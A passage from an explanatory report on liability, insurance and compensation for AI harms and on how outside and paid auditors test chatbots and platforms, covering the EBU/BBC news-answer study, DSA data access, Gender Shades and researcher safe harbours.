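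However, claims about design can succeed at trial. Hilbert describes *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a jury awarded damages, including punitive damages, against Meta and Google over the design of their social media products. That case didn't involve text written by a chatbot, so it leaves the hardest question in *Garcia* open.

### The AI LEAD Act and the autonomy defence

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Injured people could sue developers over defective designs, poor warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous products. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A business that used a faulty chatbot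 exactly as supplied might therefore not be liable under the bill, though it could still be liable under other laws.

Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. BillTrack50 showed no further action by June 2026, and there seems to have been none since. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. In October a House Democrat proposed a different bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

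California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Claimants must still prove their case, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was at fault. The EU's rule on unexpected behaviour has a similar effect for makers.

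### Insurance and compensation funds

If insurance were compulsory, an insurer would pay the insolvent app maker's €60,000. Countries already require drivers to have insurance for much the same reason. An app store could ask developers of risky apps for proof of insurance, and insurers would have a financial reason to test those apps before covering them. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deploying AI agents would discourage companies from using them if the companies had no way to manage or insure the risk.

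AI may be harder to insure than cars because one fault can affect many of an insurer's customers at once. If 1,000 app makers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of owing €100,000, an insurer covering them all would expect to pay about €100,000 a year. It could charge each one €100 plus a share of its costs. But if they all used the same model and one bad update injured a user of each app, the insurer would owe €100 million. It would need to cap its losses or charge much higher premiums.

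Insurers also commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the maker of a nudify app would struggle to buy a policy. If app stores required insurance, that would help keep such apps out, but it wouldn't pay the people in the pictures.

A compensation fund can pay people whom neither a lawsuit nor an insurer would help. In the United States, a tax on vaccines finances a fund for people with vaccine injuries. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. This works because medical research can support the list. Hilbert points to vaccine law as one model for AI reforms.

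Such a list would be hard to write for chatbots. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, not knowing about the chatbot. Any trial would have had to consider how much each of these contributed. If a fund paid without examining the cause, it would pay in many cases where the chatbot made no difference, but examining every case closely would make it nearly as slow as a court.

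With fake nudes, the harm is usually clear, but the image alone may not reveal which AI system made it because, as Hopkins and colleagues explain, different systems can produce the same output. The EU's presumptions don't solve this, because the claimant still has to identify a defendant. In 1980 California's highest court let people harmed by the drug DES sue its makers, with each maker liable in proportion to its market share, because nobody could tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Those pills were essentially the same, but image generators differ a lot in their safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones.

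A fund seems more promising here, but someone has to finance it. If the nudify trade is worth about $36 million, as The Indicator estimated, a 10% levy on it would raise $3.6 million, enough for 720 payments of $5,000. Taxing a business that governments are trying to ban would also be odd. A small levy on large app stores and image generators would raise more, and companies that pass independent safety tests could pay a lower rate.

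A company that causes harm should still be liable when a fund pays the injured person. The Directive already allows someone who has legally taken over an injured person's claim to sue in their place. A fund could therefore pay the classmate first and pursue the app maker later, if anyone identifies it.

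## Outside auditors and what they can establish

A court, insurer or compensation fund needs evidence of what an AI tool did, and the company that runs the tool has little reason to volunteer it. Much of what the public knows about nudify apps and Grok's images therefore comes from outside audits, which are tests by people outside the company. Auditors who work without the company's help often can't see enough, while those it pays see more but depend on it financially.

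### How auditors test a service

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI search tool falsely accuses local firms of fraud. The simplest method is to write the questions in advance, ask each one many times, each time in a new chat, save every answer with its date and cited pages, and count the false accusations. Repetition matters because the answers vary. If 8% of answers contain an accusation, someone who asks ten times has a 43% chance of never seeing it (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). If the auditor finds 8 false accusations in 100 answers to a question, the true rate for that question is probably between 4% and 15%. This rate applies to the auditor's wording at the time of the test, and the share of customers who saw an accusation may differ because it depends on what they typed.

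Test accounts can show whether a service treats people differently. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one respect, such as age, has each do the same things at the same time, and compares the results. The October app store tests used teenage accounts. If a difference persists across many pairs of accounts, the age setting probably caused it, but a difference in only one pair could easily be due to chance.

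Auditors can ask for donated data to get a better idea of what real people see. Volunteers install a browser add-on that records what a service shows them, or download their own records from the company and pass them on. The auditor removes private details and counts what is left. Volunteers are rarely typical users, though, and auditors can't tell from the records why the service showed a volunteer something.

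Scraping means using a program to copy public pages, such as posts or app listings. The auditor then classifies a random sample, much as the campaign group CCDH did with Grok's images. This is a good way to measure how much public material exists, but it misses private messages and anything deleted before the program copies it. It can show that the amount rose after a new feature appeared, which suggests but doesn't prove that the feature caused the rise.

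Some answers are misleading without containing a false statement, so auditors ask experts to grade them. The experts get the answers without the tool's name and grade them on a written scale. Ideally, a second expert grades some of the same answers to show how far the grades depend on the grader. Grading measures how common faults are in the sample. It can also show that a cited page doesn't support a claim, but not why the model made the claim.

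None of these methods proves intent, because false answers look the same whether the company ignored the problem or never noticed it. Evidence of intent usually has to come from internal documents, witnesses, or instructions like the ones Grok's developer published. But an auditor can establish that a company knew about a fault by sending it the results, then repeat the test later to see whether the fault is still there.

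### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

One of the largest audits with expert grading concerned the news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU is an alliance of public broadcasters, and it led the study with the BBC. The study worked like this:

1. The organisers chose 30 questions based on real audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", without trying to pick hard ones.
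2. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free version of each assistant, and asked it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.
3. A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without seeing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.
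4. The broadcasters' project teams checked every fault that the journalists had marked as significant. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The assistants had different weaknesses:

| Assistant | Any significant fault | Significant sourcing fault | Significant factual error |
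| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of factual errors, not counting misquotations. Its main problem was missing sources or sources that didn't support its claims. In one answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it treated a satirical Radio France segment as news and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant fault would have been about 34% instead of 45%. Because these faults include poor sourcing, the 45% figure doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false.

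A different mix of questions could also have made the overall result much higher or lower. Excluding sourcing faults, 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant fault, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names makes it harder for a journalist to favour one company, but the journalist could still judge all of them too harshly. The study left out AI Overviews because Google often didn't show them for these questions, so it provides no direct evidence about the product in the Munich case.

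In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant faults fell from 51% in an earlier test it ran by itself to 37% in the second round. Some of this improvement may have come from easier questions, because the EBU had to choose the second set further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The free ChatGPT in the study ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so the study's 45% figure is a poor estimate for today's assistants.

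Newer audits suggest that checking facts isn't enough. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, August 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem legitimate.

### Two routes to company data under Article 40

Outside auditors can't answer some questions without data from the company. For example, only Google knows how many people read an AI Overview and then visit no website. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines.

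Under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts on a topic. The European Commission (2025) requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need to study systemic risks. In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated systems, and its partners asked six platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content.

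Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator through an EU portal.
2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether the application meets seven conditions. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, these include belonging to a research organisation and promising to publish the results free of charge.
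3. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the company on the researcher's behalf.
4. The company must provide access, but it can ask for changes if the request threatens security or trade secrets.

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its researcher survey (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

AlgorithmWatch used this second route in the week it opened, in autumn 2025, to ask how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page and read the summary. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, its account of the request, argues that news publishers and expert organisations can't afford to produce reliable information if their readers disappear. Press Gazette reported that German media groups made a similar argument in a DSA complaint.

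Publishers can see that fewer readers arrive from search, but not how much of the drop Google's AI Overviews caused. Comparing searches with and without these summaries could mislead, because Google may show them mostly for simple questions, where fewer people would click anyway. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which Google randomly chose which users saw summaries. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) describes a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller and notes that researchers have asked platforms for their internal tests of this kind.

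In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily found AI Overviews that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. After it joined a complaint to the German regulator, summaries on political topics became less common in its tests, but it couldn't tell from these tests whether the complaint was the reason.

The outcome of AlgorithmWatch's data request doesn't seem to be public. According to Bruns, regulators had approved no Article 40(4) applications by mid-September 2026. Demand was also lower than expected. Mason Hayes & Curran, a law firm, reports that 103 researchers in the Irish survey planned 602 requests in the first year. Regulators had received 49 by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

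Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, waited almost four months and were rejected. They report in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that they failed five of the seven conditions. Although both work full time at universities, they couldn't prove that they were researchers because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts.

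Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that access to such sensitive data should be hard to get, and they advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff. That is fair for private messages or reports of abuse, but it seems excessive for click totals, which identify nobody. A regulator could also let applicants replace a document in the wrong language without starting again. The law also leaves room for disputes about what researchers may request. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that Article 40 never defines "data" and argues that platforms use this to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets.

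Blocking researchers' access to public data has at least led to a penalty. It was one reason the Commission fined X, which has six months from July to carry out its plan for fixing the problem, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

### Auditors the company pays

The yearly audits under Article 37 of the DSA avoid most of these problems, because the company has to give its auditor access to data and premises. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the law bars the auditor from charging a fee that depends on the result, auditing the same service for more than ten years in a row, or selling the company related services in the year before or after an audit.

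Auditors can be critical of the companies that pay them. In its latest risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The first rating evidently didn't change Pornhub's position. An auditor can't order a company to do anything, so the rating has little force unless the Commission acts on it.

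Scott and Jahangir also note that these documents measure companies against the risks listed in the DSA and don't establish whether users are safe. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discusses images made elsewhere. An auditor who only checked whether X had followed its own assessment could miss the risk from Grok.

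Outsiders may struggle to check the auditors' work. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (May 2026) found maladministration in how the Commission handled a request for a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment.

Six companies in the United States are about to hire auditors, although no law requires them to. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with standards for their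 controls and board reviews to follow in January.

Companies will choose auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply, which is an awkward order. These audits could still reveal more than outside tests if the auditors can examine unreleased models and internal incident reports. The public will benefit directly only if it can read the results. Apple did not sign the accord, so it doesn't cover the App Store, and no card network signed it either.

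### When an audit changes what a company does

The best-known evidence that audits work is several years old. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and the software made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, added two companies that the first audit hadn't named, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

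| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in the repeat test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a lot, while the two others, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates about as high as the named companies' had been at first. This suggests that naming a company pushes it to improve, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier and the named companies might have improved their software anyway. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have improved more on this test than in ordinary use.

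Later experience suggests that outside audits put little pressure on products they don't name. Apple and Google removed many of the nudify apps that testers named, but later tests found others. In 2026, eight years after *Gender Shades*, some face-swap apps still had filters that failed only for people with darker skin.

A legal duty to commission audits doesn't necessarily help either. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, but the law lets employers decide whether their software counts, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law.

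Whether anyone will check again probably matters more than the size of the penalty. The companies audited in *Gender Shades* faced no fine, but customers could compare their public scores, their engineers could fix the fault, and the auditors came back. Pornhub's auditor also came back, but the fix would drive visitors away. In cases like that, an audit will probably change little until a regulator makes ignoring the finding more expensive than fixing the problem.

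### Lawsuits, account bans and visas

Independent auditors often have to break a company's terms of service to test its product, because the terms commonly ban scraping and fake accounts. The company can then close the auditor's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2020, a US federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms for research into discrimination isn't a crime under the federal anti-hacking law, but the ruling doesn't prevent civil lawsuits.

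A conversation with a company can end a project. AlgorithmWatch studied Instagram with about 1,500 volunteers who donated data through a browser add-on. In 2021 Facebook, Instagram's owner, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke the terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat and shut the project down. Facebook said it hadn't intended to sue, but a small non-profit can't easily risk a lawsuit from such a large company.

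In July 2023, X sued CCDH over reports about hate speech on the platform, claiming that the group had scraped X in breach of its terms and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for what it had said, and X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for researchers, but they have less protection if a company sues only over scraping and doesn't ask for money lost because of a report.

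Governments can put pressure on auditors too. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. The five included Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, and the two heads of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Six days after the announcement, X released the Grok feature that CCDH later measured.

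The government's defenders can fairly say that these groups campaign for stricter rules as well as collecting data. But a visa ban doesn't show whether the groups' figures are right, and it may discourage researchers who don't campaign.

Lack of money is a slower problem for outside auditors. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled many grants for research on misinformation. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how platforms have also made data more expensive or withdrawn it, as when X charged high fees and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle. Careful grading is expensive too, judging by the EBU's use of 271 journalists. A group that has to raise money each year may prefer a striking new finding to a dull repeat of last year's test, even though the repeat would show whether a company had improved.

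### Safe harbours for researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow company rules for reporting faults. They also ask companies to promise not to close these testers' accounts for doing so. Independent reviewers, for example at universities, could help decide whose accounts to protect. Many software companies already make similar promises not to sue people who look for security flaws.

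Longpre and colleagues would protect only testers who follow the rules. A company could still act against anyone else, including someone who makes fake nudes and falsely claims to be doing research. The rules could require testers to use pictures of people who don't exist, store the results securely and tell the company before publishing. Those would be reasonable conditions for protection, as long as the company couldn't use the notice period to delay publication indefinitely.

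Also, the companies that most need testing are the least likely to make a voluntary promise. Lawyers at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute have proposed a law that would protect journalists and researchers who study platforms in the public interest and respect users' privacy. The law would bind companies like X too. Lawmakers would have to decide how to handle private information in public posts, because scrapers collect the words of many people who never agreed to be studied.

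Testing for child abuse images needs narrower rules, since making such an image is a crime even if the tester deletes it at once. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce this material. Licensing testers makes more sense than a general exemption, though it means the government chooses the auditors.

### Who checks the auditors

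Auditors make mistakes, and some have reasons to prefer a particular answer. Campaign groups benefit from reporting large numbers, broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, and paid auditors want to keep their clients.

Even honest grading errors can change a result. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers have a serious fault. If graders miss a fifth of the bad answers and wrongly mark 5% of the good ones, they will report 12.5% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05). If a second person then checks only the answers marked as faulty and corrects every false alarm, the figure falls to 8%. The EBU's check similarly concentrated on significant faults, so it may have missed some that the first journalist overlooked. Checking a random sample of all the answers would catch both kinds of error.

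*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends requiring companies to disclose the main findings of audits and formally evaluating auditors, possibly through accreditation. Accreditation could keep out firms that merely sell good ratings, but it could also exclude small groups like the ones that tested the app stores, so it makes more sense for legally required audits than for independent ones. Independent groups can earn trust more easily by publishing their questions, definitions and raw answers, so that the company or a rival can repeat the test.

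The best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

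Chatbots are harder to measure than smoke. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. But regulators could copy the whole arrangement for Article 37 audits. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee, so a similar fee could pay for auditors the Commission assigns. Under the accord, the six American companies could also pay into a common fund, but they would have to give up choosing their own auditors.
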